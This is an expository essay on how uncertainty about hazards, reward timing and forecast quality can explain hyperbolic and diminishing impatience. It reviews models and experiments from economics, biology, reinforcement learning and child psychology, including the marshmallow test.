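Dasgupta and Maskin explain the change of mind in the tax story with a different uncertainty, about when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird that can wait by a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but can't watch both. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later. Either fruit may ripen early, and a flock of crows may eat everything at any time.

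Suppose a fruit worth V will ripen at time T at the latest. Let q be the chance per day, seen from the start, that it ripens on any given day before then, and let h be the hazard rate for crows. The expected value of waiting for it is

V [∫₀ᵀ q exp(−ht) dt + (1 − qT) exp(−hT)].

The integral covers early ripening, and the other term covers ripening at T. Let q and h both be 0.05 a day. The raspberries are worth 100 and should be ripe by day 10, while the blackberries are worth 115 and should be ripe by day 15. At the start, waiting for the raspberries is worth 69.7 and waiting for the blackberries is worth 74.3, so the bird chooses the blackberries. If neither fruit has ripened by the end of day 10, the raspberries are about to be ready and are worth 100, while waiting for the blackberries is worth only 95.7. The bird switches to preferring the raspberries after a little over seven days.

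Both fruits become more valuable as their expected ripening dates approach. But each day without early ripening also removes a chance of an early meal, which is a greater loss when the meal is bigger. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that whenever the two options are equally valuable, the larger one is gaining value more slowly, so the bird can switch only from the later reward to the earlier one. This result depends on some assumptions about timing. For example, if only the raspberries could ripen early, a few days without any ripening could make the blackberries relatively more attractive.

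The bird benefits from this switch, so has no reason to prevent it. Dasgupta and Maskin explain real inconsistency by supposing that animals inherit urges suited to the usual kind of uncertainty. In an experiment where food arrives at a fixed time, these urges lead them to give up the larger reward for no good reason. The same explanation would have to apply to people and their tax returns, because the 15 April deadline is fixed.

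Dasgupta and Maskin's main evidence comes from experiments in the 1970s in which pigeons chose between a small reward and a larger, later one, and could change their choice before the small one arrived. Another key let them disable the option to switch. Few pigeons used this key much in the early rounds, and most of those that later used it regularly had often switched to the smaller reward. This is consistent with pigeons having an urge to take the smaller reward, learning that it leaves them with less in this setting, and finding a way around it. The experiments are weaker evidence about where the urge came from. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that a proper test would have to look at the problems that different species actually face.

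### Noisy forecasts

An agent can also doubt how good a future reward will be, without doubting that it will arrive. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) show that this doubt alone can produce hyperbolic discounting. Their agent has no time preference and faces no disruption, but it sees distant rewards less clearly than near ones.

Suppose the agent is trying to work out the utility u of a reward at time t. Its prior for rewards of this type is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σᵤ². It also imagines the reward, which gives it an unbiased but noisy estimate of u. The variance of the noise is zero for an immediate reward and grows in proportion to the delay, so we can write it as σₑ²t. When a Bayesian combines the two, the weight on the noisy estimate is

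σᵤ²/(σᵤ² + σₑ²t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σₑ²/σᵤ².

The remaining weight goes to the prior mean, μ. If μ is zero, the agent's final estimate averages u/(1 + αt). To an observer who knows u, the agent seems to be discounting hyperbolically.

With α = 0.1, we get the same numbers as before. The agent usually takes 100 now over 115 in two years, and usually chooses 115 in year twelve over 100 in year ten. Its choices can vary because the noise differs from one occasion to the next. When year ten arrives, however, it sees the 100 clearly and estimates the 115 at 95.8 on average, so it usually takes the 100. Unlike Sozou's agent, it behaves like the agent with a hyperbolic taste.

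| Source of the discounting | 100 now or 115 in two years | Plan for years ten and twelve | Choice on reaching year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic taste | 100 | 115 | 100 |
| Unknown hazard | 100 | 115 | 115 |
| Noisy forecasts | Usually 100 | Usually 115 | Usually 100 |

The agent with noisy forecasts does not want to commit to its original plan. An observer who knows how good both rewards are can predict that the agent will probably switch, but the agent itself can't. It expects its later estimates to equal its present ones on average, and it knows that they will be more accurate. From its point of view, committing now would only prevent it from using better information.

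This agent also complicates the earlier tests. It would pay nothing for a device that reduces the hazard, since it faces none, but it isn't impatient either. A better test is to look at rewards that are worse than usual. Suppose the mean of the prior is 1, the true value of a reward is 0.5, and α = 0.1. When the reward is ten years away, the agent will on average rate it at 0.75, so delay makes it look better. Neither time preference nor a risk of disruption would do this. Delay can also make losses look smaller. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, a driver would lose 2 by avoiding a pothole and 4 by hitting it. Most potholes are small, so from a distance she estimates the loss from hitting this one at only 1.3 on average, and she drives on and hits it.

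Gabaix and Laibson concede that their basic model makes the same predictions as a hyperbolic taste in an agent that doesn't foresee its own changes of mind. They propose to tell the two apart by looking at learning, since better forecasts should reduce discounting that comes from noise but not discounting that comes from taste. In one experiment they cite, monkeys seemed to discount by 10% per second in an abstract task on a computer, but hardly at all in a foraging task with the same timing. In another, people who had an hour to think before dividing up some work made more patient choices. These results suggest that understanding affects discounting, but they don't show that poor understanding accounts for all of it, and Gabaix and Laibson don't claim that it does.

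They also say that inconsistent tastes, unlike noise, should create a wish for commitment with experience. By this standard, the pigeons that learned to disable the option to switch, after facing the same choice many times, are evidence that noise doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

### Uncertain hazards in reinforcement learning

Fedus and colleagues applied Sozou's idea to reinforcement learning in 2019. In their decision process, each run begins with a randomly drawn hazard rate, which applies at every step but is not given to the program. If the rate is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k, any policy's expected total reward is the same as it would be if there were no hazard and the reward at time t were multiplied by 1/(1 + kt).

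The usual learning methods need a constant discount factor, because they work out the value of one state from the value of the next. Fedus and colleagues got round this with the identity

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ.

A hyperbolically discounted value is therefore an average of exponentially discounted values. Their program learns values for several discount factors at once and combines them in a weighted sum.

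They tested it on a simple task called Pathworld, in which the program chooses one path and follows it until it reaches the end or dies. Path number i takes i² steps and has a reward of i. With k = 0.05, the estimates from the hyperbolic method had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best of the single discount factors they tried. A factor of 0.975 was enough to choose the right path, but it gave poor estimates for the others. It values a reward of 10 after 100 steps at about 0.80, when the true figure is 1.67. The hyperbolic method did less well when its k was wrong, with an error of 0.493 when k was double the true value.

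A program using this method beat a strong standard program on 14 of 19 Atari games. But a program that learned the same set of values and then acted on an exponentially discounted one did about equally well, so the improvement seems to have come from learning over several time scales rather than from acting hyperbolically. This isn't surprising, since the games don't draw a new hidden hazard rate for every run.

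Pathworld involves only one decision, but in a longer task the program would have to choose again after surviving for a while. Schultheis and colleagues object that the method of Fedus and colleagues uses values and policies that don't change with time. If a program applies the weights 1/(1 + kt) afresh at every step, it doesn't use its survival so far as evidence about the hazard. It then behaves like the agent with a hyperbolic taste, and may abandon a plan that was right for the hazard it faces.

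Schultheis and colleagues instead let the value of a state depend on how long the program has survived. At time t, they weight a reward at time s by S(s)/S(t), as Halevy's agent does. In their continuous-time model, the best policy satisfies an equation in which the current expected hazard, α/(β + t), replaces the usual constant discount rate. They solve this equation approximately with a neural network. They also present a method for estimating a discount function from a record of decisions, and test both methods on two simulated tasks.

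## Does the equivalence survive other attitudes to risk?

So far, we have assumed that the doubtful agent is indifferent to fair gambles on the length of its life, and that it values a 96% chance of a prize at exactly 96% of the prize's value. Neither is true of many people. Changing either assumption changes the doubtful agent's plans but not the impatient agent's, because the impatient agent sees no risk in its future.

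### Aversion to a short life

The doubtful agent valued its plan of one unit a year at the average total of 20, however widely the possible totals varied. Bommier proposes a model in which an agent can care about this variation. The agent has no time preference, so it adds up the utility of its years to get a lifetime total, x. It then values that total at φ(x), where φ is an increasing function that may be curved. If φ flattens as x grows, losing ten years lowers this value more than gaining ten years raises it.

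Bommier calls this attitude temporal risk aversion. Suppose a life has two periods, each of which can be good or bad. A temporally risk-averse agent would rather be sure of one good period and one bad one, in an order decided by a coin toss, than toss a coin between two good periods and two bad ones. An agent whose lifetime utility is a plain sum is indifferent between the two options, even if it is very averse to risk within a single period.

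A simple choice is φ(x) = −exp(−kx), where k now measures how much the agent dislikes risk to its lifetime total. If k is 0.02, the doubtful agent would give up its plan for about 17 units today, rather than 20.

This attitude also makes the agent discount faster. Suppose it enjoys a constant flow of utility u and faces a constant hazard rate h. We offer it a tiny extra amount of utility, ε, at time t, which it gets only if it is still alive. If it dies at a later time T, its total is uT, and the extra amount is worth kε exp(−kuT), which is ε times the slope of φ at that total. The probability density of death at T is h exp(−ht) evaluated at t = T, so averaging over all the lives that last beyond t gives

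kε ∫ₜ^∞ h exp(−hT) exp(−kuT) dT = ε [kh/(h + ku)] exp(−(h + ku)t).

Only the last factor depends on t, so the agent discounts small additions to its plan at the rate h + ku. With u = 1 and k = 0.02, the doubtful agent's rate rises from 5.13% to 7.13%, and it gives each year 93% of the weight of the year before. Giving the impatient agent the same φ doesn't change how it ranks its plans, because it knows the discounted total each plan will bring and φ preserves the order of those totals.

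According to Bommier, the agent discounts more because it can't avoid the risk of dying young, but it can avoid a life that is both short and poor by enjoying itself early. Utility at a late date goes only to lives that are already long, where it does less good. The extra discounting isn't a hidden time preference. An agent that knew exactly when it would die wouldn't discount at all, because a unit of utility in any year would add the same amount to its total.

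The term ku is the standard measure of risk aversion, applied to length of life. If ku is 2% a year, the agent would value a coin toss between 20 and 60 years of life the same as about 36 years for certain. We could therefore estimate ku from people's choices about length of life and subtract it from the discount rate, if they could reliably tell us what they would choose.

The rate also depends on how good life is. Doubling u doubles ku, so the agent becomes less patient. With plain addition, an extra unit of utility in every year did not change the ranking of plans, but now it can change which plan is best.

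None of this makes the agent inconsistent. It maximises expected utility over whole lives, so it keeps to its plan if it continues to count the utility it has already enjoyed. If φ is exponential, the agent can ignore past utility and still keep to its plan, because past utility only multiplies the value of every remaining plan by the same number. With most other shapes of φ, an agent that ignored past utility would change its plan.

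### How longer lives affect patience

Data on saving can't easily show whether people are like this. Bommier proves that, for any fixed pattern of mortality in which death is always possible, his model can approximate Yaari's as closely as we like, even when Yaari's includes a positive time preference. The same saving behavior can therefore be explained by impatience, as in Yaari's model, or by aversion to an early death, as in Bommier's.

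The models differ when mortality changes. In Yaari's model, a higher risk of death at 70 raises the discount rate at 70 and has no effect at other ages. In Bommier's, it also lowers the rate at every earlier age if people are temporally risk-averse and enjoy being alive. A 40-year-old then expects to lose fewer good years by dying early, so has less reason to consume now in case that happens.

Bommier takes an imaginary American who was 30 in 1937 and had a discount rate of 4%, then calculates the rate for someone with the same preferences who faced the mortality of later years. In Yaari's model, the rate falls only to 3.75% by 1960 and 3.74% by 2000. In Bommier's model with the exponential φ, it falls to about 2.3% by 1960 and then rises slightly, because mortality at 30 had almost stopped falling while life expectancy was still growing, which made an early death a greater loss.

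This could affect how much people save. In another of Bommier's simulations, a worker earns $20,000 a year from age 20 to 60, earns nothing afterwards, and can buy fair annuities. Replacing the American mortality rates of 1950 with those of 2000 raises the worker's wealth at retirement by 14% in Yaari's model, because there are more years of retirement to pay for. In two versions of Bommier's model, wealth at retirement rises by 26% and 28%, because the worker also becomes more patient.

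As evidence for his model, Bommier cites American studies by Lawrance, and by Warner and Pleeter, which found higher discount rates among poorer, less educated and black people. These groups also have higher mortality, but the differences in discount rates were far too big for mortality alone to explain them in Yaari's model. The evidence is suggestive at best. Warner and Pleeter studied servicemen's choices between a lump sum and a pension, so they measured a discount rate for money, which also depends on what people pay to borrow.

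### Giving too much weight to certainty

The other assumption is that an agent weights each outcome in proportion to its probability. Experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, among others who followed Maurice Allais, found that many people instead give a sure thing much more weight than something very likely, which is called the certainty effect. In 2008, Halevy used this effect to explain diminishing impatience without assuming that either the hazard or the agent's taste changes.

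In his example, there is a 1% chance each week that a promised reward will fall through, and the person has no time preference. They choose between $100 now and $110 in four weeks, and also between $100 in 26 weeks and $110 in 30 weeks. The first choice is therefore between a sure $100 and a 96% chance of $110. The second is between a 77% chance of $100 and a 74% chance of $110.

Under expected utility, the person must prefer the earlier reward in both choices or the later reward in both, because the later reward is 96% as likely as the earlier one each time. Now suppose the person gives every uncertain outcome 10% less weight than its probability. If we treat dollars as units of utility, the values are as follows.

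| Option | Chance of payment | Value under expected utility | Value with a certainty effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 110 in 4 weeks | 96% | 105.7 | 95.1 |
| 100 in 26 weeks | 77% | 77.0 | 69.3 |
| 110 in 30 weeks | 74% | 81.4 | 73.2 |

With the certainty effect, the person takes the $100 now but plans to wait for the $110 when both rewards are distant.

For plans that run over many periods, let r be the chance of disruption in each period, and let β be the discount factor that reflects time preference alone. Halevy's discount function is

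D(t) = g((1 − r)ᵗ) βᵗ,

where g turns the chance of reaching period t into a weight. It rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. If g(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If g is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as p rises, it underweights every chance between zero and one. In the table, g(p) is 0.9p for every p below 1, and a discount function with this g has an extra drop after the present and then falls exponentially. Economists call that pattern quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

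To find when impatience diminishes, let I(t) = D(t)/D(t + 1), which measures how much the agent minds waiting from period t to the next. Halevy's definition requires only that I(0) be greater than I(t) for every later t, so that the agent minds a delay most when it starts now. Writing out both sides and cancelling β turns this into

g((1 − r)ᵗ⁺¹) > g(1 − r) g((1 − r)ᵗ).

This is true if g(pq) > g(p)g(q) for all chances p and q between zero and one, which holds whenever the elasticity of g, pg′(p)/g(p), increases with p. The elasticity is the percentage by which g rises when p rises by 1%. For a fixed q, the ratio g(pq)/g(p) falls as p rises towards 1, because g has a lower elasticity at pq than at p, so the numerator rises by a smaller percentage than the denominator. The ratio reaches g(q) at p = 1, since g(1) = 1, so it is greater than g(q) for any smaller p.

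A constant hazard now makes the agent inconsistent. After 26 weeks without disruption, the person in the example has learned nothing about the risk, which is still 1% a week. But the $100 is now certain and the $110 has a 96% chance, so they take the $100, contrary to their plan. Under expected utility, only the ratio of the two chances matters, and updating on survival doesn't change it. But g doesn't preserve ratios, so the comparison changes when a 77% chance becomes a certainty.

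The person could keep to the plan by continuing to treat the options as 77% and 74% chances, as though the danger they had escaped still counted. The economist Mark Machina has defended a similar approach. Halevy assumes that people ignore past risks and don't foresee that they will change their minds.

The impatient agent stays consistent if we give it the same g, since it treats every reward as certain and g(1) is 1. On this account, people who keep changing their minds about delays may do so because they doubt that the later reward will arrive. The account also implies that the preference for immediate rewards should weaken when those rewards are risky too, as the psychologists Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma found in 1995.

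### Inferring attitudes to risk from attitudes to time

Halevy also claimed the converse, that diminishing impatience requires g to have an increasing elasticity. As Saito (2015) notes in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, this is wrong. The rule in the table is one counterexample. Its elasticity is 1 at every chance below certainty, but it passes the test, since 0.9pq is greater than 0.81pq.

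The mistake comes from treating the certainty effect and the common ratio effect as the same. The certainty effect concerns only the step from a sure thing to a risk. The common ratio effect also applies when both options are already risky. Suppose someone who shows the common ratio effect is indifferent between a 50% chance of £100 and a 40% chance of £130. They will prefer the £130 option if we halve both chances, and the £100 option if we raise both by half. Increasing elasticity corresponds to the common ratio effect, but the certainty effect is enough to make impatience diminish.

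Saito proves a more general result that doesn't assume a particular utility function, weighting function or constant hazard. A person chooses between a smaller reward at one date and a larger reward at a later one. They discount only because they may never get the reward. Today's reward is certain, and the chance of getting a promised reward falls steadily towards zero as its date moves further away. If time is continuous, three equivalences hold:

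- The person shows the common ratio effect exactly when they discount hyperbolically, in the sense that they first prefer the later reward and then switch to the earlier one as it approaches.
- The person shows the certainty effect exactly when they discount quasi-hyperbolically. If they are indifferent once the earlier reward is available at once, they must have preferred the later one at every date before that.
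- The person satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility exactly when they never switch.

The argument for hyperbolic discounting relies on the fact that time passing without disruption raises the chances of both rewards in the same proportion. Suppose the person is indifferent on some date. A week before, both chances are lower, so the common ratio effect favours the less likely reward, which is the later one. A week after, both chances are higher, so the effect favours the earlier reward.

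To argue in the other direction, from time to risk, we need a different date for each possible probability, so Saito assumes continuous time. If time comes in whole weeks with a 1% hazard each week, dates can only produce chances of 99%, 98.01% and so on, and choices about dates can't reveal how the person treats the chances in between. In an earlier paper, Saito had claimed an equivalence in Halevy's setting of separate periods. He retracts that claim here because Chakraborty and Halevy showed that diminishing impatience doesn't imply the certainty effect in that setting.

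In *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020) then gave what they describe as the first complete account of both directions. For someone who believes that only present consumption is certain, they link the certainty effect to present bias and the common ratio effect to reversals over time.

That belief is essential, because someone who is sure of the future but has a hyperbolic taste will change their mind about delays whatever their attitude to risk. If doubt is the main cause, people who overvalue certainty should also be those whose impatience diminishes most. Saito cites one experiment that found a strong correlation of this kind and another that found none. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that attitudes to risk are the cause. Saito points out that a third factor, such as temptation, might make both certain and immediate rewards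 more attractive.

### Prizes with uncertain dates

Suppose the date of a prize is uncertain, rather than whether it will come. The impatient and doubtful agents can choose a prize set for year 10, or a coin toss that sets the same prize for either now or year 20. Both options have an average delay of ten years. The fixed date has a weight of 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and the coin toss has a weight of ½(1 + 0.95²⁰), or 0.68, so both agents choose the toss. Getting the prize ten years sooner adds 0.40 to its weight, while getting it ten years later subtracts 0.24.

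The result depends only on the shape of the discount function, because the utility of the prize multiplies both sides and cancels, whatever the prize's size. The discount function is convex, meaning it gets flatter with delay. Hyperbolic functions are also convex, so a falling discount rate doesn't change the preference.

In *Time Lotteries*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2014) gave 197 people five choices of this kind and paid them for one of their answers. One choice was between $15 in two weeks and $15 on an uncertain date, with a 75% chance of getting it in one week and a 25% chance of getting it in five. The longest delay was five weeks for one group and twelve weeks for the other.

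| | Longer delays | Shorter delays |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the less spread-out dates in the first question | 66% | 56% |
| Chose them on average over all five questions | 61% | 48% |
| Always chose the more spread-out dates | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| Always chose the less spread-out dates | 12.4% | 3.3% |

Almost nobody made all five choices as the impatient and doubtful agents would. This is weak evidence by itself, because only about 3% of people choosing by coin toss would do so either, and the group with shorter delays doesn't look very different from coin-tossers. The group with longer delays provides better evidence. If people discounted like our two agents, longer delays should have made the spread-out dates more attractive, but they made them less attractive.

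The choices also cost people very little. Even at a discount rate of 60% a year, the spread-out option in the $15 example is worth only about a fifth of a cent more. A slight dislike of not knowing when the money would arrive could easily outweigh that difference. The experiment therefore shows that both descriptions leave something out, but it doesn't show that the missing factor is large.

The certainty effect probably doesn't explain the preference for less spread-out dates. When both options had random dates, so that neither was certain, 69% of choices in the group with longer delays still favoured the less spread-out option. Across subjects, this preference was generally unrelated to overvaluing certainty, but it was stronger in people who were more averse to ordinary gambles over money.

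The kind of risk aversion Bommier describes would produce this correlation. DeJarnette and colleagues develop a version for dated prizes, in which the agent applies a function φ to the discounted utility of a prize and averages the results. They prove that such an agent prefers sure dates exactly when φ is more concave than the logarithm. With the logarithm, each year of delay subtracts the same amount, so only the average date matters. With φ(z) = −1/z, which is more concave, the impatient agent values the coin toss at −1.89 and the sure date at −1.67, so the agent takes the sure date.

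This can lead an impatient agent to attach the bigger of two possible prizes to the later date. Suppose a delay of ten years multiplies utility by 0.6, and a coin toss decides whether the agent gets a prize worth 100 or one worth 50. The agent can choose between two arrangements. In the first, the 100 would come now and the 50 in ten years. In the second, the 50 would come now and the 100 in ten years. After discounting, the first gives it 100 or 30, and the second gives it 50 or 60. With φ(z) = −1/z, the agent chooses the second because it is so averse to the chance of getting only 30. Most people would probably think that an impatient agent should choose the first, a preference that DeJarnette and colleagues call stochastic impatience.

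The published version of the paper, *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020), shows that this conflict is hard to avoid. In a very broad class of models, including many without expected utility, even a single preference for a sure date means that stochastic impatience is violated somewhere. We can accept the violation, or keep stochastic impatience and drop the independence axiom for risks that span several periods, but not for risks within a period.

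The doubtful agent is harder to adapt. The coin toss gives it a 68% chance of getting the prize, and the sure date gives it 60%. If it cares only about the prize, no aversion to risk can make the smaller chance better, and neither can any increasing weighting function g. To prefer the sure date, the agent would have to treat the coin toss and the later danger as separate risks instead of multiplying them into a single probability.

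Alternatively, the hazard rate could rise. *Supplement to “Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience”* (2020) proves that a discounted expected utility can't favour sure dates everywhere, because a discount function that fell ever faster would eventually drop below zero. It can favour them in only a finite number of periods, but those periods may cover most of a human life. A survival curve falls ever faster as long as the hazard rate's yearly increase is greater than the square of the rate. In Milevsky's illustration of retirement, this holds until about age 89.

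A 65-year-old in that illustration has an 87% chance of living to 75 and a 57% chance of living to 85. If she has no time preference and discounts only for mortality, a prize at 75 is worth 0.87 of a prize now, while a coin toss between receiving it now and at 85 is worth 0.79, so she prefers the sure date. But the risk of death over the few weeks of the experiment is far too small to explain what people chose.

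## Do people discount because they doubt that the future will come?

The certainty effect can explain diminishing impatience only if people doubt, at least slightly, that a promised reward will arrive. Experimenters can't observe this doubt directly, but they can add to it or try to remove it and see whether people become more or less patient.

### Adding risk to both payments

Keren and Roelofsma (1995), in *Immediacy and Certainty in Intertemporal Choice*, split their subjects into six groups. Each group chose between 100 guilders and 110 guilders four weeks later. For three groups the 100 guilders would come at once, and for the other three it would come after 26 weeks. The experimenters also varied the chance of payment, which was the same for both sums. These are the shares that took the 100:

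| Chance of payment | 100 now or 110 in 4 weeks | 100 in 26 weeks or 110 in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 54% | 25% |
| 50% | 39% | 33% |

When payment was certain, people were much less willing to wait if the wait began immediately. The gap between the two columns is 45 percentage points in the first row and only 6 in the last.

Neither impatience nor doubt alone predicts this change. A 50% chance of payment halves the expected utility of both sums, so the impatient agent and the doubtful agent would both choose as before, even if the impatience were hyperbolic. An explanation based on doubt also needs the certainty effect, which favours the 100 guilders only when they are certain.

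But the same figures would fit someone who trusts the experimenter completely and is tempted by money only when it is both immediate and certain. The experiment therefore doesn't separate doubt about the later payment from a preference for immediate money. If we treat guilders as units of utility, someone with no time preference would take the 100 now only if they thought the 110 had less than a 91% chance of arriving. The experiment didn't measure people's beliefs, so we don't know whether anyone was that suspicious.

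The money was also imaginary. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, notes that Weber and Chapman confirmed the result in 2005, again with imaginary money. Baucells and Heukamp found a similar result in 2010 with real payments, but they paid out on only three of 3,757 decisions. A person who knows this may think even a "certain" reward is unlikely to be paid.

### Payments that people trusted

Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, paid subjects real money and took steps to make the promised payments credible. The subjects were 80 undergraduates who lived on campus and had locked mailboxes. They addressed their own envelopes, and campus mail guaranteed delivery. They also got Andreoni's business card, with a promise that he would have any missing payment delivered by hand. Even the sooner payment came a week after the experiment, so that neither date was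 more convenient. In a companion survey, all 80 said they believed they would get their money.

Each student made 84 decisions, one of which counted. In each decision, the student divided 100 tokens between a payment in one week and a payment four or eight weeks after that. A token was worth 20 cents at the later date and between 14 and 20 cents at the sooner one. The experimenters told students the chance that each payment would be sent, and rolled a ten-sided die at the end of the session to determine whether it would be.

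Under standard expected utility theory, halving both probabilities shouldn't change how a student divides the tokens, because only the ratio between them should matter. But when both probabilities dropped from 100% to 50%, 85% of students changed at least one of their 14 divisions, and those who did changed about 11 on average. Students put all their tokens on a single date in 81% of decisions when both payments were certain, but in only 26% when each had a 50% chance.

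The students also favoured whichever payment was certain. When the sooner payment had a 100% chance of arriving and the later one 80%, they gave the sooner payment a larger share than when the chances were 50% and 40%, although the ratio is the same. The difference averaged 15% of the budget. When the later payment was certain, they shifted towards it by a similar amount, which a taste for early money can't explain. When neither payment was certain, the standard theory predicted their choices well. Andreoni and Sprenger suggest that the present may attract people because it is certain rather than because it is tempting.

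The *American Economic Review* published three comments and a reply in 2015. Much of the dispute is about why students spread their tokens more when payments were risky. Suppose a student divides $20 between two dates, and each payment independently has a 50% chance of arriving. She has a 50% chance of getting nothing if she puts everything on one date, but only a 25% chance if she splits the money equally. The standard theory gives this protection no value of its own because it values each date separately and then adds the values. But someone who dislikes a bad total, like the agent in Bommier's model, would want the protection.

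Cheung (2015) removed the protection by using a single lottery to settle both payments, and the effect fell by half. When he replaced the token budgets with lists of choices between two options, the effect disappeared. *Identifying Time Preferences With Experiments*, a separate comment, argues that people's known dislike of payoffs that rise and fall together predicts the pattern. Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015) show that a suitable weighting of probabilities can also produce the pattern, if people care about the combined risk of the two payments.

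Miao and Zhong (2015) ran a richer experiment. Their results favour models that separate a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to move consumption between dates, and they found no need to assume a special preference for certainty to explain them. *Risk preferences may be time preferences* defends the standard theory, arguing that the results fit once we distinguish when people receive money from when they spend it. In their reply, Andreoni and Sprenger (2015) maintain that researchers can mistake the risk of not being paid for present bias, an extra preference for whatever comes immediately.

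The students also discounted at about 30% a year, both when payment was certain and when each payment had a 50% chance. All of them said they expected their money, but a small doubt could still explain this rate, because 30% a year is only about 2% over four weeks. A student with no time preference would discount at this rate if she were sure of the sooner payment and thought the later one had a 98% chance of arriving. She would probably still say that she believed she would be paid, so a yes-or-no question is too coarse to detect a doubt of this size.

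The 30% is also a discount rate for money. Some of the token budgets offered a return equivalent to more than 2,000% a year, so anyone who could borrow at ordinary rates should have taken the later payment in those cases, however impatient they were. The experiment shows that people care about explicit risk, but we can't tell from it how much of the remaining 30% is time preference.

### Putting off work

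Reddinger avoided the problem with money by asking people to divide up work instead. His 180 subjects, recruited through an online labour market, counted the zeros in strings of sixteen digits. They chose how to divide 360 of these tasks between one Wednesday and the next, once on the Monday beforehand and again on the first Wednesday, when some of the work was due.

At the main exchange rate, putting everything off reduced the work from 360 tasks to 288, so even a patient person had a reason to wait. Reddinger therefore measured present bias by how much people's choices changed between Monday and Wednesday. He expressed it as an additional factor on all future effort, where 1 means no present bias and lower values mean more.

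In the usual version of such an experiment, people make many decisions and the experimenter picks one to carry out. Reddinger told some subjects in advance which exchange rate would count, which day's decision would count, or both.

| What subjects knew when choosing on Wednesday | Chance that the choice counted | Factor on future effort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the rate nor the day | 10% | 0.895 |
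| The day | 20% | 0.775 |
| The rate | 50% | 0.336 |
| Both | 100% | 0.281 |

People were much more eager to put off work when their decision was certain to count. The last two estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.2, because they rely on a single exchange rate and use other parameters from the first group. They are also too close to distinguish. Present bias was almost as strong when the decision had a 50% chance of counting as when it was certain to count, so the experiment doesn't show a jump at 100%.

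Doubt about the future seems too small to explain the factor of 0.281. A worker who thinks that next week's tasks may never fall due has a reason to put work off. But dropping out meant losing a $5 bonus, and of the 188 people who finished their work on the first Wednesday, 180 returned and did the second Wednesday's work. If workers expected this return rate, the 4% chance of not doing the later work would justify a factor of about 0.96. A certainty effect could lower that number, but to explain the result it would have to give a 96% chance a weight of 0.28.

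A simpler reading is that people wanted to avoid unpleasant work that was due immediately, and were less tempted to avoid it when their decision probably wouldn't count. The same could be true of Keren and Roelofsma's subjects. Finding that risk reduces present bias therefore doesn't show that doubt caused the bias.

### Children and broken promises

Another approach is to change whether people trust the person making the promise. In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one treat now or get a second by waiting until an adult returns. Psychologists have often used the waiting time to measure self-control. *Rational snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) studied how the waiting time depends on what the child believes about the adult.

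Before the test, some children dealt with an experimenter who proved reliable, and others with one who proved unreliable. According to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*, children in the reliable group waited an average of 12 minutes and 2 seconds, compared with 3 minutes and 2 seconds in the unreliable group. Nine of the 14 children in the reliable group waited the full 15 minutes, but only one of the 14 in the unreliable group did. Aslin had expected a difference of a minute or so.

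This experiment separates belief from taste better than the experiments with added risk do. Both groups faced the same treats and the same wait, and a short encounter with an adult is unlikely to change how much a child cares about later pleasures in general. But the groups were small, and being let down may also put a child in a bad mood, which could make waiting harder.

A later study of three- and four-year-olds, *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, provides some evidence against that explanation. Children in its baseline group waited about 12 minutes on average. Children who had met an adult who failed to keep commitments waited about 9 minutes if the outcomes had been bad, and only about 6½ if the outcomes had been good. If disappointment were the main reason for giving up, the children with good outcomes should have waited longer than those with bad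 ones.

A child may also have to trust someone other than the adult. *Does promising facilitate children’s delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* describes an online experiment in which five- and six-year-olds depended on a partner to wait as well. The children waited longer when the partner promised to wait than when the partner sounded unsure.

These results show that belief has a large effect on waiting, but they don't measure how impatient the children are. If two treats are twice as good as one and waiting is painless, a child with no time preference should wait if the second treat has at least a 50% chance of coming. A child who finds waiting boring would need better odds. Five children in Kidd and colleagues' reliable group also gave up early, possibly because of taste, boredom or remaining doubt.

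A child who trusts the adult completely can still have a good reason to give up. According to Medical Xpress' *Quitting marshmallow test can be a rational decision* (2013), the psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable argue that changing one's mind about waiting can be rational when the timing of the reward is uncertain. Suppose the adult is equally likely to return after 5 minutes or after an hour. At the start, the average wait is 32½ minutes, so a child who thinks the second treat is worth a wait of 40 minutes should begin to wait. If the adult hasn't returned after 5 minutes, the child should stop, because the remaining wait is 55 minutes.

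The child gives up because she learned in those 5 minutes that the treat would come late. Her taste hasn't changed, and she never doubted that the treat would come, but to an observer her choice looks exactly like a failure of self-control. A test in which the child doesn't know how long the adult will be away therefore measures a mix of her patience, her trust in the adult and her guess about the length of the wait.

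### How a hazard can become a taste

All these experiments treat doubt as something in a person's mind. Danger could also cause discounting through natural selection. If our ancestors often died before they could enjoy a delayed reward, selection may have favoured those who wanted things sooner, whether or not they thought about the risk.

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, work out what discount rate natural selection would favour. They assume that people have preferences for things like food, shelter and status, and that selection shaped these preferences through their effects on reproduction. They don't assume that people calculate how each decision will affect their number of descendants.

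Suppose that each individual survives each year with probability S and inherits a pattern of reproduction, with an expected xₜ offspring at age t. A newborn has a chance of Sᵗ of reaching age t. Suppose also that the population grows by a factor of φ each year. A child born t years from now will then be a smaller part of the population than a child born today, by a factor of φᵗ. The growth factor that goes with a given pattern of reproduction is the one that satisfies

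1 = (S/φ)x₁ + (S/φ)²x₂ + (S/φ)³x₃ + …

Selection favours the pattern with the highest growth factor. A birth at age t therefore has a weight of (S/φ)ᵗ, which is an exponential discount function. In continuous time, the discount rate is the mortality rate plus the population growth rate.

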